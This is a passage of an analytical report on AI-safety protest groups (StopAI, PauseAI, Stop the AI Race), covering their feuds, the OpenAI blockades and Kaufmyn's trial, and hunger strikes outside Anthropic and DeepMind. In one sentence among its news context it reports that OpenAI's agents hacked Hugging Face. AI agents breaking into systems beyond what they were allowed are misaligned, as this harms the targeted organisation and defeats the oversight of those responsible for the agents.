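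Shah's role at Anthropic explains why StopAI might see him as an opponent. It is harder to explain why StopAI would see Bengio that way, or Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom it has criticised on social media. Yudkowsky co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and has argued for years against the race to AGI. He and StopAI agree almost completely about the danger.

StopAI's goals may be the reason. The group believes that nobody can ever control AGI, so it has little use for research into controlling it. It may even see such research as harmful, because the research lets companies claim that somebody is working on the problem. By that reasoning, a safety researcher who keeps talking to the companies is part of the project StopAI wants to end. This is an inference from StopAI's published position, and it fits Bengio better than Yudkowsky, who has himself called for a halt.

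The hostility has won StopAI at least one well-known supporter. Émile Torres, a philosopher and leading critic of effective altruism, appeared on the first episode of StopAI's podcast and posted a photo in a StopAI T-shirt. Torres has called effective altruism "sort of a cult" and warned in 2025 that some of its members might start to talk about using force to prevent AGI, a risk Torres blamed mostly on Yudkowsky's writing. That November, StopAI reported that one of its own founders had renounced nonviolence, and Torres denounced him too.

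Other groups besides StopAI quarrel with the AI safety establishment. ControlAI, which lobbies politicians and holds no demonstrations, criticises Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the field's main funder, for more than 500 words in its strategy document. Elmore, who came out of effective altruism, wrote in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* that she no longer thought it worth her time to persuade its members. She predicted that the movement would split into one camp that sides with the AI industry and another that campaigns against it. Elmore and StopAI therefore have much the same complaint, but StopAI's protesters go into other people's conferences to make it.

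### PauseAI falls out with PauseAI US

Elmore's manner has caused a second split, between PauseAI and PauseAI US, which both obey the law. Da Rui and Fournes noted in their mid-2026 post that PauseAI US takes a different approach. Around the start of September 2026, Fournes emailed supporters to say that PauseAI "officially disendorses" the current leadership of PauseAI US.

His reason was that PauseAI criticises harmful actions but condemns attacks on people's character, and he considered such attacks incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence. A forum thread, *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, collected examples of what he seems to have had in mind. Elmore has written that it is wrong to work for the AI companies, to defend them, or to have friends with a stake in them. She has also argued that the people who build dangerous AI might one day face something like the Nuremberg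 trials of Nazi leaders. One participant read that as a call for state violence, and another replied that societies use trials instead of violence.

According to a critic in the thread, Elmore defends this style on the grounds that the emergency is real and polite criticism is too easy to ignore. In the critic's summary, Elmore also argues that an angry confrontation may be the first step in changing someone's mind, and that publicly criticising individuals brings in donations and recruits. Several participants thought the international PauseAI had overreacted. They argued that people must be free to judge one another's character, and that it was absurd to treat such judgements as a kind of violence.

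Two forum comments describe something like a radical flank effect within PauseAI itself. One person had hesitated to join Pause AI UK because, as an outsider, they assumed that PauseAI endorsed Elmore's approach. Another had disliked PauseAI for about a year because of things the local American group had done. Two self-selected comments on one forum can't show how common this reaction is. But in both cases a harsher group put someone off a milder one that shared its name, which is what a negative radical flank effect would look like, and StopAI was not involved.

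Other participants hoped for the opposite effect. One said that an extreme group can push the limits of debate and so benefit a moderate one, even if the two don't coordinate. Another suggested that a funder could persuade Elmore to give up the PauseAI name and run a more openly combative organisation, so the movement would have a "good cop" and a "bad cop".

Yudkowsky wrote that in the international group's position he would be frantic to cut ties and would probably change his organisation's name to do it. Elmore had accused StopAI of taking PauseAI's name, which PauseAI might now have to give up because of Elmore.

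PauseAI US is therefore moderate compared with StopAI but radical compared with the international PauseAI. Any test of StopAI's effect on PauseAI has to account for this. Someone who turned against "PauseAI" in 2026 may have been reacting to a padlocked door, Elmore's posts, or both.

### Where the groups still meet

PauseAI US says it has not worked with StopAI since StopAI was founded. Yet PauseAI and StopAI were both among the groups behind a march in San Francisco on 11 July 2026, according to *San Francisco*, an article on the German left-wing site Rote Fahne News. The article reported that about 350 people marched, that police closed streets for them and that there were no confrontations. It names only "PauseAI", which could mean either PauseAI organisation. If it was PauseAI US, Elmore's group must not count backing the same march as working together.

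A third group, Stop the AI Race, made this possible. Its one demand, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026), is that every major AI company's chief executive promise to pause if all the others credibly do the same. StopAI marched behind this demand even though it had sworn never to accept a pause. Because the march was Stop the AI Race's, StopAI could join without winning the argument about a ban, and PauseAI could join without approving of StopAI's methods.

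PauseAI keeps its distance from StopAI, but the groups are also connected indirectly in Britain, through members of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* describes a London march at which PauseAI's leaders talked about existential risk while other speakers raised different complaints about the technology industry. Da Rui and Fournes say that PauseAI organised its February 2026 march in London jointly with groups concerned about present-day harms. Morgan names the host as Pull the Plug. Roger Hallam, a founder of Extinction Rebellion, had publicised Pull the Plug's launch. Members of Extinction Rebellion also mentor StopAI, helping it build a healthier internal culture after Kirchner's disappearance.

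Both groups also attract people whose main worry is not extinction. StopAI did this deliberately, by broadening its message. PauseAI is more wary of it, but a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. He said that volunteers work to keep the message to politicians and journalists on extinction. Supporters who join either group because they are worried about their jobs may care less than the founders did about the old argument over whether to seek a pause or a ban.

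### What each side gains from the distance

PauseAI's main benefit from the split is that it can present itself as law-abiding. Elmore told Goldman that her Washington trip was "democratic change through democratic means". She can say that more convincingly because she has expelled people who wanted to do otherwise and can name them. The rules about signs and sidewalks also make it easier to deal with the police and the companies' security guards. It is unclear how much this has helped, since no politician or official seems to have said that they met PauseAI US because it had broken with StopAI.

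Reputation may matter most for funding. One participant in the September thread claimed that large funders dislike PauseAI US and are reluctant to support the international PauseAI because of the association. This is hearsay, but if true, it would give the international group a practical reason to cut ties. It would also be the reverse of the funding effect Haines saw in the civil rights movement.

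StopAI gains the freedom to use tactics that PauseAI would forbid, and a reputation for refusing to compromise. That reputation appeals to people whom the AI safety movement rarely reaches. Wynd Kaufmyn started going to StopAI's meetings after she met Kirchner and Reichstadter at a protest in support of Palestine. She told Morgan that AI is a problem because corporations run the world, and that for her the campaign is about being anti-establishment and anti-fascist. Someone with those views might see little point in joining PauseAI, which checks its signs for references to blood and clears its plans with security.

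The distance hurts StopAI too. Attendees of an Effective Altruism Global conference are among the few people who already take extinction from AI seriously, and some could have become donors, expert witnesses or volunteers. StopAI's protester introduced the group to them with insults. Meanwhile, PauseAI must keep explaining that it is a different organisation, and each explanation links the two names again.

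## What came of StopAI's blockades of OpenAI?

StopAI's blockades do not seem to have slowed OpenAI's work. They led to the trial of one protester, Wynd Kaufmyn. A leading AI researcher testified for her, but the jury convicted her. Journalists took little interest in the trial when it opened, but her week in jail made news as far away as India and Israel.

### The plan of October 2024

The October 2024 press release with the 99 percent figure announced a sit-in at noon on the 21st at the entrance gate of OpenAI's office on Florida Street, San Francisco. The organiser who posted it to a forum said police would arrest Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who would block the gate again as soon as they got out, repeating this until a court kept them in jail to await trial. At trial they would plead necessity, the defence that a person broke the law to prevent a greater and imminent harm.

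The organiser had more modest hopes for the blockades than those in the press release, and wanted only to be a "thorn in OpenAI's side" and get people's attention. The organiser thought stopping AI would take many communities working to restrict its data, labour, uses and hardware. In the post, the organiser cited a 2023 poll in which 63 percent of Americans wanted regulators to prevent superintelligent AI, but doubted that most of them felt strongly, since clicking an answer takes little commitment. The blockades were meant to show those people that they could act.

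In the most ambitious part of the plan, the organiser thought an acquittal might leave StopAI free to keep blocking AI offices and data centres. But one jury's verdict does not bind another, so police could have arrested the same people for blocking the same gate the next day. An acquittal might still have made prosecutors reluctant to bring further charges.

Winning would also have been difficult. Under California's standard jury instructions, a defendant who pleads necessity has to prove, as more likely than not, that:

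- she acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm to herself or someone else;
- she had no adequate legal alternative;
- her act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided;
- she believed the act was necessary, and a reasonable person would have believed so too;
- she had not substantially contributed to the emergency herself.

StopAI was going to have trouble showing that there was an emergency. The organiser's case for extinction rested on what an AGI would do over a very long time, and the post dismissed the idea of AGI within a year. The organiser therefore wanted to base the plea on harms that OpenAI was already causing, such as disinformation and deepfakes, but blocking one gate would do little to prevent them. Kaufmyn later argued from extinction instead, telling KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that there was a credible risk of it within one to three years.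 Her claim makes the danger urgent, but a jury would still have to believe that blocking a door could avert it.

The second condition was also a problem, because a prosecutor could argue that marches, letters and meetings with politicians were legal alternatives. StopAI would have to answer that these don't work fast enough. The organiser acknowledged that climate activists had tried the same defence with mixed results.

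Commenters on the post worried more about the press release than about the law. One critic of the 99 percent figure also objected to the exclamation marks, the bursts of capital letters and the long paragraphs that an outsider could not follow. This commenter suggested testing future texts on people who had never heard of AI safety, and the organiser broadly agreed. The advice applied equally to the trial, since jurors are the kind of people the commenter had in mind.

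### The first blockades

StopAI had begun its blockades before it published the plan. Its event page lists a blockade of the road outside OpenAI's building on Third Street on 12 September 2024, and blockades of the Florida Street entrance on 24 September and 21 October. On the same page, StopAI invited supporters to the trial of Kirchner and Reichstadter on 6 January 2025, though it expected a delay of a few weeks. It said the defendants would plead necessity because OpenAI "is building something that could kill everyone". The extinction argument had replaced the present-day harms that the organiser wanted to rely on.

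That trial did not take place in January or later in 2025. StopAI also held lawful protests. It promised in its invitation to a 10 January protest at OpenAI that people would just hold signs and nobody would block a road or an entrance. The page lists 18 attendees.

### The chained doors

StopAI's invitation for 22 February 2025 also advertised a "legal protest" calling for justice for Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who had publicly accused the company of breaking copyright law and was found dead soon afterwards. The invitation said someone had killed him. San Francisco's medical examiner had ruled his death a suicide, which his parents dispute.

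About 35 people came, according to *Protesters gather against OpenAI, show support for Suchir Balaji*, a report in the student newspaper Golden Gate Xpress. Balaji's mother spoke at length about the evidence. Kirchner said the group was not claiming that AI had killed Balaji and only wanted a full investigation.

The protest then became illegal. Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that the protesters were going to lock the doors, and invited everyone to join in civil disobedience. Reichstadter said they had a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives. He put a steel chain through the handles of the front door and locked it, and several people sat down in front. Some of them chanted that resistance is justified when whistleblowers die.

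The offices were closed that Saturday, so the chain kept few people, if any, from their work, but OpenAI called 911. Fox LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reported that StopAI had said at least six people would risk arrest. Five sat at the entrance, and police arrested three of them for trespassing, then cut the chain with bolt cutters.

Choosing a Saturday makes more sense as a way to get publicity and a court case than as a way to delay the development of AGI. It also weakened the necessity plea, because it is hard to claim that locking an empty office prevented an emergency. StopAI also raised a suspicion about Balaji's death that the medical examiner had rejected. This gave sceptics something easier to attack than StopAI's strongest point, which was that the heads of AI companies themselves admit the danger.

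Later coverage made the action sound more disruptive than it was. In a short radio report, *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, Levy (2025) described three members chaining themselves to the doors to stop employees from going to work.

### The subpoena and Reichstadter's return to OpenAI

Prosecutors charged Kirchner, Reichstadter and Kaufmyn with trespassing and other misdemeanours. KQED reported that all three readily admitted blocking OpenAI's business and were going to trial to publicise their cause. They hoped to question Sam Altman, who had once said that the worst outcome of AI was "lights out for all of us".

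Altman was served with the subpoena on stage in November 2025. The public defender's office said its investigators had already tried to reach him several times at OpenAI's headquarters and through its online portal, according to Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event*. The episode made national news. Reichstadter credited the blockades for it, and he was right that there would have been no subpoena without a criminal case.

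Altman's lawyers asked the court to throw out the subpoena. On 21 November Judge Maria Evangelista left the decision to the eventual trial judge, and in December the court quashed the subpoena. Kaufmyn said her lawyers hoped to issue another, but reports of the trial do not mention any testimony from Altman.

Kirchner did not turn up to the hearing on 21 November, and Evangelista issued a warrant for his arrest. OpenAI locked down its offices the same day over threats that the authorities attributed to him. The start of the trial was postponed from 5 December to 29 January.

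A judge had barred Reichstadter from OpenAI's premises, but on 3 December he announced on X that he would keep protesting there. Police arrested him outside the headquarters the next day, and on 5 December the county jail was holding him without bond. This roughly matched the 2024 plan, except that it happened 14 months late and Reichstadter acted alone.

### Kaufmyn's trial

Kirchner had vanished by the time the case reached court in 2026, and only Kaufmyn stood trial. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* describes the press conference StopAI held an hour before she was due in court. About 20 members came, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet there. Kaufmyn said the court had told her only the previous Thursday to appear, which left little time to publicize the press conference, and that many people were probably watching the livestream. She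 faced up to a year in jail and guessed she would get about 30 days.

She did not yet know whether the judge would let her plead necessity, but she expected the trial to last about ten days if so. The judge apparently allowed it, since IBTimes UK reported that the jury rejected the defence. Getting it before the jury was a modest success for StopAI, because judges often prevent juries from considering it in protesters' trials.

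Kaufmyn's main witness was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook. He argued that companies should have to give rigorous safety guarantees to keep developing more capable AI. His testimony supported her belief that the danger is real, but it supported PauseAI's conditional pause at least as well as StopAI's permanent ban. It also could not settle whether chaining a door in February 2025 was necessary to prevent that danger, which the jury had to decide.

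StopAI had said the trial would be the first time a jury of ordinary people was asked about the threat of extinction from AI. This was nearly true, but Russell had testified about AI's dangers about a month earlier, in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission. According to AP's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk* (2026), Russell was an expert for Musk's side, at $5,000 an hour, and described dangers from discrimination to job losses. Musk himself brought up superhuman AI. But the judge had warned the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", whereas those risks were the core of Kaufmyn's defence.

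The jury found her guilty on every count. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026), a press release of 9 June, lists four:

- interfering with a business;
- trespassing with intent to interfere with a business;
- unlawful assembly;
- refusing to disperse at a riot.

Despite its violent-sounding name, the last of these also covers people who stay at an unlawful assembly after police have told them to leave. None of the charges alleged that anyone was hurt. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, nevertheless said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end".

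Kaufmyn told supporters that the verdict had surprised her, given Russell's testimony, and made her "disappointed in humans". This suggests she expected the jurors to acquit her once they understood the risk. They may have understood it and still thought she should have moved to the sidewalk, as the police asked. No juror seems to have explained the verdict publicly.

### Three convictions or four?

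The district attorney lists four convictions, but Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, says only three remain. She told Gazetteer SF that Judge Michael Begert dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of First Amendment issues.

The two accounts are compatible. The press release came out on the day the district attorney announced the verdict and gives 22 June as the sentencing date, so it could not have included anything the judge did afterwards. Begert also had a plausible reason to dismiss the charge, since the California law on interfering with a business exempts constitutionally protected activity. But Mishaan's word is the only public evidence for the dismissal, and most later coverage ignored it. In August, the American news programme Democracy Now! still reported, in *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, that Kaufmyn was in jail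 for charges including "interfering with a business". Most likely, the jury convicted her on four counts, the judge dismissed one, and journalists went on using the press release.

If Mishaan is right, the dismissal was StopAI's only legal victory. It was a narrow one because the judge left in place the convictions for trespassing, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse, and a future blockade would lead to the same charges.

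Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in custody. She had to serve seven, starting on 14 August, because each day served counted as two. He also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, a condition Mishaan planned to challenge, and to pay fines and fees that she could work off with 128 hours of community service.

### The cases against Reichstadter and Kirchner

Neither founder seems to have been tried. Gazetteer SF described Kaufmyn in June as the first StopAI member to stand trial in San Francisco, and no news outlet seems to have reported an outcome for either founder since. The cases may still be open, or prosecutors may have dropped or settled them without press coverage.

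Reichstadter was out of jail when Kaufmyn's trial opened and spoke at the press conference. Gazetteer SF called him the best-known activist "currently affiliated with Stop AI", although the group has said it removed him in 2025. His legal position was probably worse than Kaufmyn's, because he also faced charges over the 2024 blockades and had allegedly defied a court order.

Kirchner could not be tried because he was missing. The last reported step in his case was the November 2025 warrant. At the same press conference, Kaufmyn begged him on the livestream to get in touch.

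### Did the blockades hinder OpenAI?

StopAI had promised in its press release that blockades could stop AGI. The group is known to have blocked OpenAI's road or doors four times between September 2024 and February 2025, and there is no sign that any of these blockades delayed a product or a training run. Sixteen days after the protesters chained the door, San Francisco's mayor spoke at the opening of a new OpenAI headquarters in the same part of the city. OpenAI did not respond to KQED's request for comment on the case.

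The plan also depended on having people to replace those who were arrested. Courts can order protesters to stay away as well as jail them, and Reichstadter and Kaufmyn both received such orders. Each blockade therefore left fewer people for the next one. A movement with thousands of volunteers could absorb that, but StopAI consisted mostly of a few people who had once shared a house in West Oakland.

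### Press coverage

The plan did better at its other aim, publicity. The subpoena made national news. The verdict got local coverage, such as Local News Matters' *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (2026), and Kaufmyn's jailing in August drew coverage from much further away. The Guardian reported on it, and the Indian broadcaster NDTV and, in part, IBTimes UK retold the Guardian's story. In Israel, ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), or "First in the world", reported in Hebrew that the jury had not accepted Kaufmyn's fear as a reason to break the law.

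Kaufmyn had previously spent short periods in jail for protests over nuclear weapons, Nicaragua, Western Sahara and Palestine, but she was not the first person jailed for any of those causes. "First person jailed for an anti-AI protest" is an easy headline, but StopAI can use it only once.

The timing also helped the jailing get press coverage. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face the month before, more than 1,000 researchers at leading AI laboratories had signed a letter warning that AI might outrun human understanding and control, and Senator Bernie Sanders was calling for a pause. The jailing of a 69-year-old over the same worry fitted that week's news. Only one reporter had come to the opening of her trial, though her worry was the same then. Kaufmyn said she felt vindicated when prominent people raised similar concerns, but they do not seem to have got those concerns from her.

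Democracy Now!'s coverage of Kaufmyn's arrest gave more time to a lawful campaigner than to StopAI. The programme played a recording of Kaufmyn speaking from jail, in which she began with AI systems that might take control and kill everyone, and went on to the war in Gaza, surveillance, fascism, lost jobs, suicides and mass shootings. It then turned to Connor Leahy of the lobbying group ControlAI, who spoke for several times as long. Leahy's goal is close to StopAI's, since he wants governments to treat building superintelligence like building a nuclear bomb, but he advised viewers to contact their representatives. The programme might well have invited him that month without Kaufmyn's arrest.

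### Expert support

StopAI received more support from experts than its reputation within AI safety would suggest. The best example is Russell's testimony, which he gave even though StopAI had spent part of 2025 disrupting events held by people who share his concerns. After the trial he said that Kaufmyn "stood up for her beliefs and is being punished". He thought it more unreasonable to let private companies put everyone at risk for profit, but he did not tell others to chain doors.

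David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, went further. At the press conference before the trial, he urged people to take direct, nonviolent action against AI and said Kaufmyn could go down in history as the "Rosa Parks of AI risk". Kaufmyn played down the comparison because her sentence was so short. Krueger founded Evitable, a nonprofit that StopAI's press coordinator called loosely affiliated with the group, so he is not a neutral observer.

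Two experts are too few to show that blockades have become respectable among researchers. But Russell had no such tie to StopAI, and a jail sentence did not deter him, so his case is evidence against the critics who expected any association with StopAI to be toxic.

### Recruits

The blockades do not seem to have brought in many new members. StopAI's events drew 18 people in January 2025 and about 35 on the day of the chained doors, when some came because of Balaji. About 20 came to the opening of Kaufmyn's trial, and about 20 gathered after her sentencing. These counts are small and rough, and the events were of different kinds, but they show no growth while public anger about AI was rising. Gazetteer SF wrote that the group had little online presence and that its organisers were hard to reach, which would have made it difficult for sympathetic newspaper readers to join.

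The tactic may be spreading without StopAI. On Monday 10 August 2026, four days before Kaufmyn went to jail, police removed 13 students from OpenAI's Washington office after a two-hour occupation (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). Nothing links the students to StopAI. Sit-ins are an old student tactic, and they could have thought of this one without having heard of Kaufmyn.

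### The turn towards City Hall

Kaufmyn said StopAI had begun shifting its focus towards City Hall before the judge ordered her to keep away from OpenAI, though the order would have pushed her in the same direction. She saw legislators as "the ones that need to stop those companies".

The group's first target was Rafael Mandelman, president of the Board of Supervisors, San Francisco's legislature. Kaufmyn had known him since he sat on the board of City College, where she was a union organiser, and he had once come to her divorce party. She hoped to win over all the supervisors, especially him.

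San Francisco cannot ban AGI in the United States, let alone worldwide. The supervisors could at most pass a resolution or hinder AI companies through local building and permit rules. But winning over a politician she already knew was a more realistic goal than stopping OpenAI with a padlock. Her criminal record for the blockade might interest Mandelman or make him wary of meeting her. Neither seems to have said publicly whether they have met.

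## What came of the hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind?

Between the blockade of February 2025 and his jailing that December, Guido Reichstadter held a legal, month-long hunger strike outside the headquarters of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Two men in London soon began hunger strikes outside Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Neither company met the strikers' demands, but one of the London strikers, Michaël Trazzi, went on to found Stop the AI Race.

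### Reichstadter's 30 days at Anthropic

Reichstadter, who was 45, set up a folding chair and a chalkboard on Howard Street on 1 September 2025. From then on he took only water, vitamins and electrolytes, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*. On the first day he gave the lobby's security guard a letter for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asking for a meeting about the dangers of AI.

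He wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives by developing AI, and to spend its resources on halting the global race through international negotiations. He also wanted Amodei to explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. One man's hunger strike was unlikely to make any company grant the first two demands. By the ninth day, though, he would have settled for the third, so Anthropic could have ended the strike with one conversation. "My goal is to either stop work, or receive an explanation," he told Wilkins in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*.

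Reichstadter stopped after 30 days. Morgan mentions no medical emergency and no concession, and Amodei does not seem to have offered one. After a month of appealing to Anthropic's conscience, Reichstadter used his closing statement to call the AI race a "malignant conspiracy" and accuse "corrupt and inept governments" of protecting it.

### Trazzi and Sheremet at DeepMind

Trazzi, then 29, had worked in AI for three years, mostly on safety, before he began making films and interviews about it. He started his strike on 5 September. He had been to a small, brief PauseAI protest and found it frustrating. He told Transformer, for *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that a one-day protest puts no pressure on a company and that activists have to come every day and be "actually annoying". He also cited Gandhi's fasts. Like StopAI's founders, Trazzi thought PauseAI's methods were too weak,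 but he did not join StopAI and stayed within the law.

Denys Sheremet came from Amsterdam and joined him on the third day. He had dropped out of a master's degree in AI because he decided that the main problem was companies racing to build human-level systems, and had co-founded a group called Together Against AI. He said he would stay for one to three weeks unless Google acted.

Trazzi ended his strike on Thursday 11 September, after he fainted and two doctors advised him to eat. Sheremet carried on, and that Saturday Reichstadter coached him by video call on what to take. Sheremet's own three-week limit would have run out on 28 September. Reichstadter told Wilkins that nobody had coordinated the strikes in advance. Transformer also counted a hunger strike in India among that year's protests.

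### What Trazzi asked for

Trazzi asked for much less than Reichstadter. In an open letter, he asked Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to state publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models (the most advanced at any given time) if all the other major AI companies in the West and China did the same. In Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025), he made a weaker request, that Hassabis promise not to *release* more such models if the others stopped too. A company could keep that promise and still train new models in private.

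Both versions were conditional, so Hassabis could have agreed without changing anything immediately. Trazzi chose the demand for that reason. In *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI 'catastrophe'* (Waite, 2025), he said he had looked for something that would improve the world and that Hassabis might agree to within a couple of weeks. He hoped other chief executives would then make the same promise until there were enough to coordinate a pause.

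This made his strike radical in tactics and moderate in goals. PauseAI wants governments to stop companies from training more powerful models, whereas Trazzi wanted one executive to make a one-sentence public statement. Journalists did not always distinguish his demand from those of other activists. The San Francisco Standard wrote that both Trazzi and Reichstadter were asking for a halt on condition that other companies paused, although none of Reichstadter's demands listed in the same article included that condition.

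### How the companies responded

According to Morgan, neither company responded publicly, and neither immediately gave Business Insider a comment. Trazzi posted that a close colleague of Hassabis had passed his letter along.

Several researchers from DeepMind and from Meta's nearby offices stopped to talk to the strikers, while many others walked past looking at the floor. During Waite's interview, a part-time researcher came out to ask about the protest because he thought the discussion was important. According to a forum reader who followed Trazzi's posts, Trazzi also spoke to David Silver, one of DeepMind's best-known scientists, who was vaguely sympathetic. A sceptic on the same forum pointed out that some DeepMind staff had been very worried about AI for years, and doubted that the strike would change anything they did.

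The closest thing to a concession came in January 2026, when a Bloomberg journalist asked Hassabis about a collective pause and he replied "I think so", according to Financial Express. His answer resembles the public statement Trazzi had wanted, but it came four months later, and nothing connects it to the strike. Trazzi does not seem to have found it sufficient, since his campaign kept demanding a formal commitment.

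The press took more interest. Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge covered the strikes, and Waite's interview ran in Dazed, a London culture magazine with young readers. The two or three strikers got this attention without an arrest or a court case.

### Why target Anthropic?

Anthropic was an odd target, because it has a reputation for taking safety more seriously than its rivals. Trazzi admitted on a forum that protesting outside the most reckless company would make more sense at first glance. A few hours before his own strike, he explained why Anthropic might still be the better choice:

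- StopAI's protesters had already got into trouble at OpenAI, so Reichstadter would probably have lasted less time there.
- Many Anthropic employees cared about safety and might argue about the strike among themselves. Trazzi believed such employees had been one of the two main pressures on Anthropic over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024.
- Amodei had talked so much about the dangers that he would look inconsistent if he acted against a man protesting over them.
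- Anthropic's leaders were much more likely than OpenAI's to agree to a meeting.
- A strike at one company might lead to strikes at others.

Only the last of these clearly came true, and Trazzi helped to make it come true himself. Reichstadter did not get his meeting.

The most persistent critic on the forum had talked to Reichstadter before the strike. He argued that a hunger strike works when it has a just demand, a wise strategy, a group of supporters and a target who will either give in or look like a villain. He thought this one did not meet those conditions, because no AI company would shut down its main business for a few outsiders. He also expected it to make the strikers' views more marginal. The public can see from a fast that somebody is terrified of AI, but people need to know why scientists are worried, which is hard for a hunger striker to explain.

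Trazzi replied that these objections applied mostly to Reichstadter, since Hassabis could reasonably grant Trazzi's demand. The critic accepted the distinction but thought the promise would be useless, because the other companies would never agree to stop unless the US government made them. He suggested that Trazzi ask Hassabis to lobby the government instead. Another reader thought the demand was clever because DeepMind would give up so little by agreeing, and said that winning it would be a publicity victory for "the Pause AI crowd". The critic's alternative looks weaker now, since Trazzi said in September 2026 that industry leaders had already asked the US government to regulate AI and been rebuffed, as Africanews reported.

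Before Trazzi started, one person told him that DeepMind could wait him out if he was not willing to die, and that if he did die, the movement would lose someone more useful alive and DeepMind should still ignore him. This is a good argument against using a hunger strike as a threat, but Sheremet's announced time limit showed that he was not making a threat. It is a weaker argument against Trazzi's plan, which the same person summed up as "If I do this, other people might". Sheremet had already joined by then.

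That person also conceded that the strike had attracted publicity, but worried that it would make AI activism as a whole look more like StopAI, which would be a negative radical flank effect. On a second forum, a commenter thought Reichstadter's strike was closer to "delusional self-harm" than to legitimate protest and reported the post about it to the moderators, so that nobody would copy him. Another commenter said that people in effective altruism were too quick to dismiss protest. He had reviewed the research on large nonviolent protests and was about 90 percent confident that they work, but he was very unsure whether this applied to hunger strikes.

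No one in the debate had asked people outside the movement what they thought. The debate is good evidence that the hunger strikes divided AI safety supporters, but poor evidence of their effect on the public.

Readers could easily have concluded from forum posts and Wilkins's article that StopAI was behind both strikes, although Reichstadter had apparently left the group by then. Trazzi's forum comment described him as part of StopAI, and Wilkins's article carried a picture credited to the group. *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* (Remmelt, 2025) reposted Trazzi's statement to the forum and urged anyone thinking of joining to take vitamins and electrolytes. Remmelt was apparently Remmelt Ellen, whom Morgan names as an adviser to StopAI.

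### Stop the AI Race

Trazzi built Stop the AI Race around his DeepMind demand, which he now addressed to the chief executive of every major AI company. On the weekend of 21 March 2026, nearly 200 people joined the group's march in San Francisco from Anthropic to OpenAI and then to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Trazzi called the march the biggest AI safety protest in US history. By Yeni Şafak's count, the London march the month before had been larger.

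Members of both PauseAI and StopAI took part, as did Reichstadter. Futurism also mentioned former tech workers, researchers and members of a group called QuitGPT. The hunger strike had made Trazzi known, but he did not ask anyone else to fast.

The July march was larger. Financial Express put the crowd at about 400, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* gave the San Francisco Chronicle's figure of more than 200. One marcher, Aleesa Carbo, held a fellowship at MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers and whose graduates often go on to work at companies such as Anthropic. She said protests might not be enough alone but could encourage people to contact their representatives. People with careers in the field were now willing to march with a former hunger striker, which counts against the fear that the tactic would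 repel them.

Stop the AI Race's proposal is close to PauseAI's and much milder than StopAI's. It would let people keep using existing AI systems while companies paused the training of larger ones, and encourage researchers to move to narrow AI and safety. But Trazzi's manner has become harsher. In September 2025 he insisted on the forum that he had not portrayed Hassabis as a villain. In July 2026 he led the crowd in chanting expletives about Altman and Amodei.

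Turnout then fell to about two dozen people at the march on 17 September 2026 (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). It was a Thursday morning, when most people were at work, but PauseAI was gaining volunteers at record speed that month, so growing alarm did not automatically bring more people to Trazzi's protests. The campaign had also begun asking employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to quit and the city to declare a local AI state of emergency. Another organiser, Hunter Glenn, said both parties should take up AI safety.

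Stop the AI Race has also gained more conventional allies. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, a web page for a walkout called for 20 October 2026, lists the campaign as a partner alongside National Nurses United, the consumer group Public Citizen and the Women's March. Neither PauseAI nor StopAI is on the list. The nurses' union may not know about Trazzi's fast, but the fast did not keep his campaign out of the coalition.

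### The strike of November 2026

On 23 November 2026, four days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Elliot Callender, 22, started another hunger strike outside its headquarters. He objects to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* introduced him without mentioning any organisation.

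Callender listed eight conditions and said he would end his strike if any one of them was met, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). Some were as ambitious as Reichstadter's, such as Anthropic halting all its AI development and putting at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty, or governments ratifying one. Others concerned Callender himself, such as his health declining past limits he had set, or finding a better use for his time.

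One of the conditions under which Callender would leave was that Anthropic put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products. He would then take the same demand to OpenAI. Anthropic had already warned investors in its share prospectus that AI could end humanity, so he was asking it to warn its customers too. As with Trazzi's demand, the company could agree without giving up its business, though labelling every product would cost more than making a conditional promise.

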